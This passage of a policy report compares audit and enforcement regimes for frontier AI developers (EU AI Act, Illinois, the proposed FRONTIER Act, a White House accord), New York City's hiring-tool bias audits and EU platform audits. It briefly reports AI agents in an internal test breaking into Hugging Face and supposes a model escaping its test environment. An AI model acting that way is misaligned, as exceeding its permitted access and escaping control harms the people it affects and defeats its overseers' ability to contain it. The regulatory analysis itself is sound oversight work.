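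The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That improves the prospects of a floor, but a bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. President Trump has objected to measures that could hinder the industry and has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

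### The White House accord

Trump's preferred approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he signed on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator independently checks the controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

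The board committee is a useful addition because it can overrule managers who want to launch on schedule. But the accord is voluntary. As the National Law Review points out, it creates no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise the companies, and sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods. Larkspur could choose its own auditor and replace a strict one, as it could in Illinois, but it would not have to answer to an attorney general. The accord acknowledges that Congress may eventually turn the four layers into law.

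The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this freedom as an advantage because companies can hire whichever auditor they prefer without the drawbacks of government licensing. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, might punish a company that broke its public promise. This would not apply to a developer that never signed the accord, since it would have made no promise to break. A case against Larkspur would be fairly simple if it had promised an external audit and never commissioned one, but much harder if it had commissioned a superficial audit, because the accord calls for "robust" controls without defining the word. Cato asks who would decide what is robust, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from prosecution.

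The accord also lets each company keep its audit results private. A company can have good reason to withhold parts of a report, because a detailed account of how a model failed a biological-weapons test could help someone misuse the model. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions for this reason and lets an official check them. Under the accord, Larkspur could announce that an outside auditor had approved its controls and withhold the whole report. The FTC would then need to obtain the report to tell whether the announcement was true.

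## One developer under three sets of rules: coverage, fines and duplicate audits

Suppose a developer called Larkspur earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI development over the past three years. In Europe and the United States, it sells a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the AI Act and the Illinois law both apply to it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Larkspur would also be a very large developer under federal law, though the Illinois audit would probably lapse.

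| | European Union | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | The model and the developer's documents | Compliance, mainly with the developer's own framework | Compliance, and the adequacy of framework and safeguards |
| Who does it | AI Office or experts it appoints | An auditor that Larkspur hires | An auditor and a licensed IVO, both hired by Larkspur |
| How often | When the AI Office decides | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly audit; assessment report at least every six months |
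| Who receives the findings | European Commission | Larkspur in full; two state offices and the public with redactions | Larkspur and the Under Secretary in full; the public with redactions |
| Maximum fine | $600 million (3 percent of turnover) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation per day |

### When a violation pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic analysis of this problem in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He treated an offence as a choice that depends on how likely the punishment is and how severe. In its simplest form, breaking a rule does not pay when

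*p × F > G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the violation. This version assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome and that detection always leads to the fine.

Larkspur's gain could come from launching earlier. If a new model will earn $1 billion a year in profit, skipping an 11-day safety test is worth about $30 million. If skipping the test breaks the rule in question, each fine deters Larkspur only when the probability of detection is high enough.

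| Fine | Amount | Detection needed to deter a $30 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU, at the ceiling | $600 million | More than 5 percent |
| FRONTIER Act, one year of violation | $365 million | More than 8 percent |
| FRONTIER Act, 90 days of violation | $90 million | More than 33 percent |
| Illinois, four violations at the maximum | $10 million | Cannot deter |
| Illinois, one first violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |

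A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of Larkspur's revenue. Illinois would have to prove at least 11 violations, and get the maximum fine for each, before the fines totaled more than $30 million.

These results depend heavily on how much Larkspur gains by skipping a test. If it skipped a three-month laboratory trial instead of an 11-day test, it would gain about $250 million. The EU's maximum fine would then deter Larkspur only if the chance of detection were above 42 percent, and the $90 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

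The probability of detection depends on the kind of check. A compliance auditor who asks for the record of a required test will usually notice if it is missing. If the chance of detection were 80 percent, a fine of $38 million would deter the $30 million violation, and the FRONTIER Act's daily fines would reach that sum in 38 days. Illinois requires the same kind of audit but does not impose a fine that large. The EU can impose one, but it has only about forty people to detect violations.

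However, the two existing regimes could help each other. Officials in Brussels can read the redacted audit report that Larkspur publishes for Illinois. If reading it raised the Commission's chance of detecting a violation from 3 percent to 6 percent, the expected fine would double from $18 million to $36 million, and skipping the test would no longer pay.

Becker's analysis also suggests that regulators could save money by raising fines instead of hiring more inspectors. This is attractive when few people can evaluate a frontier model. But a court may be reluctant to impose a $600 million fine for one missing test, and a company may ignore even a huge fine if it thinks its chance of being caught is close to zero.

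### What the formula leaves out

Authorities rarely start with the maximum fine. If the Commission fined Larkspur a tenth of the ceiling, or $60 million, the Commission would need a detection rate above 50 percent to deter the $30 million violation. If Larkspur paid five years later and could earn 10 percent a year on the money until then, the fine would cost it about $37 million in today's money, and the necessary detection rate would rise to about 80 percent. If there were also an even chance that a court would annul the fine, the expected cost would fall to $19 million, and even certain detection would not deter the violation.

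Other consequences can cost a developer far more than a fine. If Europe accounts for a fifth of Larkspur's revenue, withdrawing all its models there for 30 days would cost it about $330 million in sales. A court could also issue an injunction under the FRONTIER Act, which would force Larkspur to comply instead of paying fines and continuing as before. Business customers might also leave after a bad audit, and someone injured by the model could use the skipped test as evidence of negligence.

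Illinois's fines are too small to deter much, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from reputation and liability. Larkspur's redactions therefore matter more there than they would under a law with large fines.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement deters companies. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (2011), Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack reviewed studies of pollution control and concluded that inspections and penalties reduced later violations both at the plants the regulator had targeted and at others. But a pollution inspector can measure a known substance at many similar plants. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so their managers will have few cases from which to estimate the risk of being caught.

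### Rich in capital, poor in revenue

Thresholds exclude some developers whose models could be as dangerous as Larkspur's. An example would be a start-up that has raised $8 billion, spent $6 billion of it on AI development, earned $40 million over three years and trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

The AI Act has no revenue threshold for its systemic-risk duties, so the start-up has the same duties as Larkspur. The start-up's maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3 percent of its small turnover. For a company about to raise money, an earlier launch could easily be worth more than that.

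In Illinois the start-up needs no audit and faces no penalties for breaking its reporting duties. It would also be exempt from the federal audit, because its revenue is $10 million below the threshold. But the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would fine any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a report on a new model or to report a serious incident. Emergency orders could also stop the start-up's work. The House bill's approach is better than the Illinois rule, since reporting costs very little for a company with billions in the bank.

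Ownership could change the start-up's status. The Illinois General Assembly defined affiliates to include companies under direct or indirect control, so a rich parent's revenue counts. The federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would treat a technology giant as the start-up's affiliate if the giant owned it through a holding company, but not if it owned it directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by copying the Illinois definition.

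### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run, study or change the model. The AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. It presumes that risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and lists no exemption for open weights in any of them. New York exempts universities doing academic research, but Illinois does not.

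The FRONTIER Act would not exempt open-weight developers either. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires the developer to publish a new report, including any assessment of catastrophic risk under its framework. That makes sense because users can retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so testing it with its refusals intact shows little about how people may use it.

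Enforcement is harder once a model's weights are public. Larkspur can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but an open-weight developer cannot delete copies from other people's computers. An emergency order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with it, and would normally cover modified versions of the model. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was working alone. Audits of open models are therefore useful before release, and a yearly audit could easily come too late.

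### A developer with no office to visit

All three sets of rules can cover a developer in another country. The AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The FRONTIER Act would make a large foreign developer name three contacts and list any US offices, but none of the contacts would have to be in the United States.

Fines work badly against such a company. If it has no assets in Illinois or elsewhere in the country, it may not pay, and a fine that nobody can collect does not deter, however likely detection is. A regulator has more leverage if it can control the company's access to customers, as the Commission can but Illinois cannot. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could bind a US cloud company that knowingly helped to run the model, but only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk.

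| | European Union | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with little revenue | Same safety duties as Larkspur; fine up to €15 million | No audit, no penalties for reporting failures | No audit, but daily fines for reporting failures |
| Open-weight developer | No exemption if the model carries systemic risk | No special exemption | No special exemption; new report when it releases the weights |
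| Foreign developer | Must appoint an EU representative | Covered if the model operates in the state | Covered, with no duty to appoint a US representative |

A foreign developer that gives away its model weights may have no local customers to lose and no control over the copies already in circulation.

### Before anyone outside can use the model

A model can cause harm before its developer sells it. In July, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. The AI Act's main duties apply when a developer places a model on the market, so they may not cover a model that Larkspur uses only in-house.

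The US rules apply earlier, because in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. The framework that Illinois requires must also address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The federal bill also defines a serious incident more broadly than the state laws do. Its definition includes loss of control over a model, even if no one is hurt. The July breach would probably have met that definition, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it to the Under Secretary.

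Selective releases fall between internal use and public sale. If a developer released a model to customers under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the FRONTIER Act would let it delay publishing its report on the model. The developer would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of the release. This would protect sensitive projects while keeping the government informed, but outside researchers would have to wait for the report.

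### A threshold that new methods can get around

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it has bought. The 10^26 figure covers training and fine-tuning, but not the computing power a model uses when it answers. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which doesn't add to the training total.

Distillation is a harder case. A developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with much less computing power. Suppose Larkspur trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a rival uses its answers to train another with 2 × 10^25. The rival's model is below the US threshold, however capable it is, but above the EU's. Under the federal bill, an emergency order against Larkspur's model could extend to later models trained largely on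 its outputs, but the ordinary audit duties have no such rule.

Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That would include a capable distilled model and exclude an old one that took a lot of compute to train. But someone would have to measure performance, and a developer might not know before training whether it would need an audit. A sensible law could keep the compute threshold, so that developers above it know in advance that they need an audit, and let the regulator add a model below it if tests show dangerous abilities. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify models below its compute threshold as carrying systemic risk.

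### One set of evidence, several verdicts

If Trahan's revised bill preserves stricter state laws, Larkspur could face a state audit, a federal audit, a federal assessment and a European evaluation of the same model. Much of the evidence would be the same, since an auditor in any of these regimes might want Larkspur's test records, the names of those who approved a release, and proof that the weights are secure. The Illinois and federal compliance audits also cover nearly the same questions, so one report could serve for both with small changes.

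Test results can also be reused across jurisdictions if the evaluators describe exactly what they tested. A model's ability to coach an amateur through laboratory work does not depend on the country. But Larkspur might sell a version with stricter filters in Europe, and a result for the American version would not show whether those filters work.

The verdicts are harder to share, because an Illinois auditor checks only compliance while a federal IVO would judge adequacy. The AI Office has to consider harmful manipulation, which the American definitions of catastrophic risk leave out. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

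Sharing evidence could still save a lot of work. Suppose one audit takes 15 person-months, 10 to collect evidence and 5 to judge it against the law. Three separate audits would take 45 person-months, while three that shared the same evidence would take 25. Auditors could spend the 20 saved on developers that nobody has examined yet.

The advantage of duplicate audits is that a second auditor may find what the first missed. If each auditor has a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation and they work independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 36 percent. In the earlier example, a $90 million fine would be just enough to deter Larkspur with two audits, but not with one. Regulators could keep part of this benefit by sharing routine evidence and repeating only the most important tests. They should use a different evaluator for those tests, since two auditors with the same method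 will probably make the same mistakes.

### What mutual recognition would require

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a check made under another jurisdiction's rules. Illinois already has a one-way version, because it can accept federal rules that are at least equivalent to its own. For the Commission to accept an American audit, or for an American regulator to accept a European one, the regulators would have to agree on the tests, the format of the report and who may conduct the audit.

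Independence is probably the hardest of these. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, says evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Illinois and the Commission have less definite rules, so one could reject an auditor the other accepts. The simplest solution is to recognise only auditors who meet the strictest participating regime's rules, though this would further reduce the already small number of auditors available.

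The regulators would also need to share confidential information. In Illinois, Larkspur may forbid its auditor to copy documents, which could leave the auditor with little to send abroad. The FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports from public-records requests but has no similar clause for compliance audits, so the government might have to rely on general protections for trade secrets. A European regulator would want to know those protections were sufficient before it sent an unredacted report to Washington. Each regulator would also have to keep the right to repeat a test, and would have to tell the others when it barred an auditor.

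Governments have started on the technical part. An international network of AI institutes, including those of the UK, US and EU, has agreed on principles for making evaluations reproducible and transparent, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). In February the network was still discussing what information to share and how to evaluate whole AI systems as well as models. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that South Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. Joint tests are useful practice because both sides can see why their results differ.

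Political support is broader but less specific. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with sufficient access. They also ask governments to coordinate standards and consider an international institution that could enable verification.

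The statement is not binding and does not create a testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at its launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Most frontier developers are therefore based in countries whose leaders did not sign.

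Britain, France and Japan joined six other governments and nine companies in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November. The text, which the Dutch government published, promises a common framework for evaluation and a standard format for publishing non-sensitive findings. That format would make reports easier to compare, but the declaration does not oblige any government to accept another's audit. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

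The Commission could begin using Illinois audits without any agreement. Once Larkspur has an Illinois audit report, the Commission could request the unredacted version under Article 91 if it needs the report to check compliance with the AI Act. It could accept the auditor's evidence, reach its own verdict and use its limited staff time for tests the auditor did not run.

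## New York City's hiring law: an AI audit duty with little compliance

No duty to audit frontier developers has taken effect yet, but New York City has required audits of a simpler kind of AI since July 2023. Employers there that use software to screen job applicants must have it tested for bias every year and publish the results. Researchers who checked 391 employers in autumn 2023 found audit reports from 18.

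The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", which score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

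### An audit with no pass mark

The audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Dividing the women's selection rate (0.4) by the men's (0.5) gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

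Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), tells employers that the law doesn't require specific action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The department enforces the law but does not approve auditors, so employers find and pay their own. An auditor cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have helped develop the tool, or have a direct financial interest in either company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

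The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, so a full year of unaudited use could cost up to $546,500. Failing to notify an applicant is also a violation, and an employer that screened thousands of people without notice could owe far more if a tribunal counted each applicant separately.

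### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

If a hospital ranks applicants by a software score worth 40 percent, an interview worth 30 percent and references worth 30 percent, the law covers the software because the score counts for more than any other criterion. A second hospital uses the same software but gives the score and the interview 50 percent each. The score counts for more than it does at the first hospital, but it doesn't outweigh the interview. Unless it lets the score overrule the interviewers, the second hospital can conclude that it needs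 no audit.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the law provides no formal way to challenge such a conclusion, and favors covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. The law's narrower definition gives employers a reason to rely less on software, and one company told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. But an employer can also avoid the audit by changing only how it describes its hiring process, and applicants would not know whether the process itself had changed.

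The duty falls on employers, even though most of them lease their tools from vendors. A city can regulate a bank in Manhattan more easily than a software company in another state, but the bank and its auditor usually cannot see the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings.

### Looking for reports as an applicant would

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and e-mailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which produced two more reports.

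| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures might differ for warehouses or restaurants.

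Even a perfect search would not have revealed how many employers broke the law. If no report turns up, the employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may never have heard of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have kept its audit private, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are violating the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' e-mails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

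This uncertainty also makes enforcement labor-intensive. Suppose that, of 100 employers with no published report, 60 don't use a hiring tool, 25 use one in a way the law doesn't cover, and 15 are breaking the law. An investigator would have to examine about seven employers' hiring records, on average, to find one violation, because the employers' websites wouldn't show which of them were breaking the law. Applicants can't help much either, because without the required notice they are unlikely to know that software is ranking them.

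### When publishing is riskier than a fine

An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives federal officials and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. Its lawyers may reasonably advise it not to publish and to risk the city's fine, especially if they think the city is unlikely to notice. In the deterrence condition, the employer's gain from hiding a bad audit is avoiding a lawsuit.

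The published results are consistent with this. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with two poor results from its website before the student search began, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

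Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 44 reports, containing 116 audits by 11 firms up to November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits, so employers do not hide every bad result. But the collection covered only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

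Many of the published audits also reveal little about bias. In 83 percent of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose the tool also screened 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool advanced them instead, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

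Auditors may use "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful result. At least one audit relied on applicant scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real people. Audits based on real applicants could also mislead, because the rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

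A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, but it doesn't require bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The court provision gives employers an incentive, missing from New York's law, to test their tools, though applicants might never see the results.

### One violation or seventeen

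In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two.

The complaint system was partly to blame. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general hotline, with made-up complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and carried out a fifth of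 those in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so DCI stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These violations were unproven, and one company could account for several, but the gap is still large. The department had a workbook for these reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had complied.

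Both reviews also covered only companies that had published audits, because the department took the names from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from those audits. The department therefore could not have found an employer that had hidden a bad result or never commissioned an audit.

### The city's reply

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. Its point about resources is more persuasive, since a consumer agency cannot inspect the hiring records of thousands of employers.

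It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to train staff to handle complaints, consult the technology office, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. But it declined to research why people complain so rarely, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified, though it said it might look at some of them.

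Published accounts differ on whether the department may act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. The text of the law supports Timko and Schmidt's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't require a complaint first.

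The department's approach may be changing. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. A new research and analytics division should help it with complicated cases. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing the city's existing laws. In *Local Law 25* (2026), the council also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

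### A dozen developers instead of thousands of employers

Frontier developers will also be the first to judge whether an audit law covers them. Only Larkspur, the invented developer, knows exactly how much computing power it used to train a model, but an investigator with its records could check whether the total exceeded 10^26 operations. An investigator would find it much harder to establish how heavily a recruiter weighed a software score, because there may be no record of it.

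The small number of developers also makes a missing report easier to interpret. An official could check a dozen websites in a morning. Illinois's required disclosure statements will also give the state a list of companies that should have an audit. If Larkspur is on that list and doesn't post a report when one is due, it will find it hard to argue that the law doesn't apply. A private company that keeps its revenue secret and claims to be just under the $500 million threshold would be harder to catch, as would a foreign developer that never files a statement.

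Null compliance is more likely to affect incident reports. If one of Larkspur's models escapes from a test environment, Larkspur first decides whether the escape meets the law's definition of a reportable incident. If it decides that the escape doesn't, officials receive no report, just as they would if no escape had happened. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition would give Larkspur less discretion. Officials enforcing frontier laws can also receive complaints from people who know more than job applicants do, since Larkspur's engineers would know about the escape and could report it.

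Illinois has copied other weaknesses of the hiring law, including letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, who need no license. Researchers tested this way of hiring auditors with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Illinois officials will at least receive the reports instead of having to search for them, but they have no duty to review them. New York's officials had 32 companies' audits and still missed most of the potential violations.

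## Audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year, and most have published their reports in two rounds since late 2024. Like frontier developers, these companies run software that outsiders cannot easily inspect, and they must assess risks that have no agreed measure.

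The Commission enforces the duties that apply only to very large platforms, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, public health or children. Every member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that supervises the smaller platforms based there. A coordinator can also enforce a very large platform's ordinary duties, such as handling complaints, unless the Commission has opened a case on the same matter.

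### Hired, paid and vetted by the platform

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 37 of the DSA, which sets the conditions for auditors. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result. It may do these audits for the same platform for at most ten years in a row, but the article sets no minimum, so a platform can change auditors every year.

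The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform itself to check whether the auditor meets the conditions. No public body licenses auditors for this work. A firm that audits the platform's accounts may also do the DSA audit. If several firms share the work, each must be independent, but they can pool their expertise, so an accounting firm can bring in engineers.

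The auditor must give "reasonable" assurance in judging compliance with each duty, which means high but not absolute confidence. Accountants also offer "limited" assurance, reporting only that they found no sign of a material error. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that few precedents exist for giving reasonable assurance on something as hard to measure as a company's internal systems.

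For each duty, the auditor must give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explain why it cannot reach one. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that broke one duty out of eighty gets the same overall opinion as one that broke forty.

Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend corrections. The platform then has one month to set out in writing what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

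### The first two rounds

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits in the first round (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist company, audited Wikipedia. The results Zornetta lists for each service differ widely when added up by auditor.

| Auditor | Services | Duties met | Partly met | Not met | No verdict |
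|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 583 | 33 | 4 | 28 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 169 | 22 | 22 | 55 |
| KPMG | 3 | 162 | 38 | 4 | 25 |
| FTI | 1 | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 19 | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 110 |

The auditors found that platforms fell short on 132 of the 1,195 duties they judged, or 11 percent. They gave no verdict on another 110, 53 because the Commission was investigating and 57 for other reasons, mainly a lack of evidence. Booking.com and Zalando, both audited by Deloitte, account for 48 of those 57.

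EY found shortfalls in 6 percent of the duties it judged, while Deloitte and KPMG each found them in about 21 percent. EY's clients may have complied better, and five of its ten audits covered Google services, which probably share staff and procedures. The firms may also differ in strictness, which could be tested only by having two of them audit the same platform. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight audits on a duty about influencers' advertising and found that every platform passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently.

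The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds, though KPMG has an interest in the subject as one of the auditors. Auditors reached negative conclusions on 6 percent of the duties they judged, down from 11 percent in the first round. The share of services with a negative overall opinion fell only from 84 percent to 83 percent, because breaching one duty is enough for a negative overall opinion.

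The fall probably reflects some real improvement, since platforms had a year to write missing policies and repair their reporting. Part of it may also come from differences between the rounds, because four services were new in the second and X had changed its auditor. Some results got worse. Negative conclusions rose from 15 percent to 43 percent on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service.

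The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX should also have published their first audits but had not done so by December 2025, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). So few services must be audited that KPMG's staff could easily see which reports were missing, whereas researchers could not do this for New York's employers.

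### A pass by the platform's own standard

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) criticises the large accounting firms for not saying what the law requires. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the DSA as its audit criteria and added the management's own definitions of vague terms. Facebook had decided, for example, that answering a complaint "without undue delay" meant within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in which EY explained why one of Facebook's definitions was inadequate.

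The firms can reply that the Commission wrote the rules this way. The delegated regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Its preamble says that if the platform meets a benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". So an auditor who thought 72 hours was too slow would still pass Facebook.

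Holznagel answers that the DSA requires audits to assess compliance with the law itself, not with a platform's reading of it. His legal argument is good, because a delegated regulation cannot narrow the act it supplements. But the Commission can hardly blame a firm for following the text of the regulation. The Commission could fix much of the problem by publishing its own benchmarks, as it has begun to do with its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Gjorgjiev and colleagues expect those guidelines to influence the third round of audits.

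Holznagel also objects that the audit firms avoided assessing the technology that matters most. In its report on YouTube, EY expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar disclaimers. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended, but that is a better reason to test them than to exclude them. The systems that recommend videos and posts are among the main sources of the risks the DSA is meant to reduce.

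Zornetta found that the auditors relied more on testing samples, such as individual decisions to remove a post, than on reviewing the platforms' internal controls. Few of them compared a platform's published statistics with the entries it had sent to the Commission's public database, though this would have been a fairly easy way to catch errors.

Risk assessments were harder to audit. Albert reports that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented procedure and whether its safeguards corresponded to the risks it had listed. Larkspur's compliance auditor does much the same when it confirms that staff ran the multiple-choice test. Albert accepts that there were no settled benchmarks for going further. That makes the audit firms' caution understandable, but the public was left with little outside judgement of whether the platforms had found the right risks.

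### No verdict while the Commission investigates

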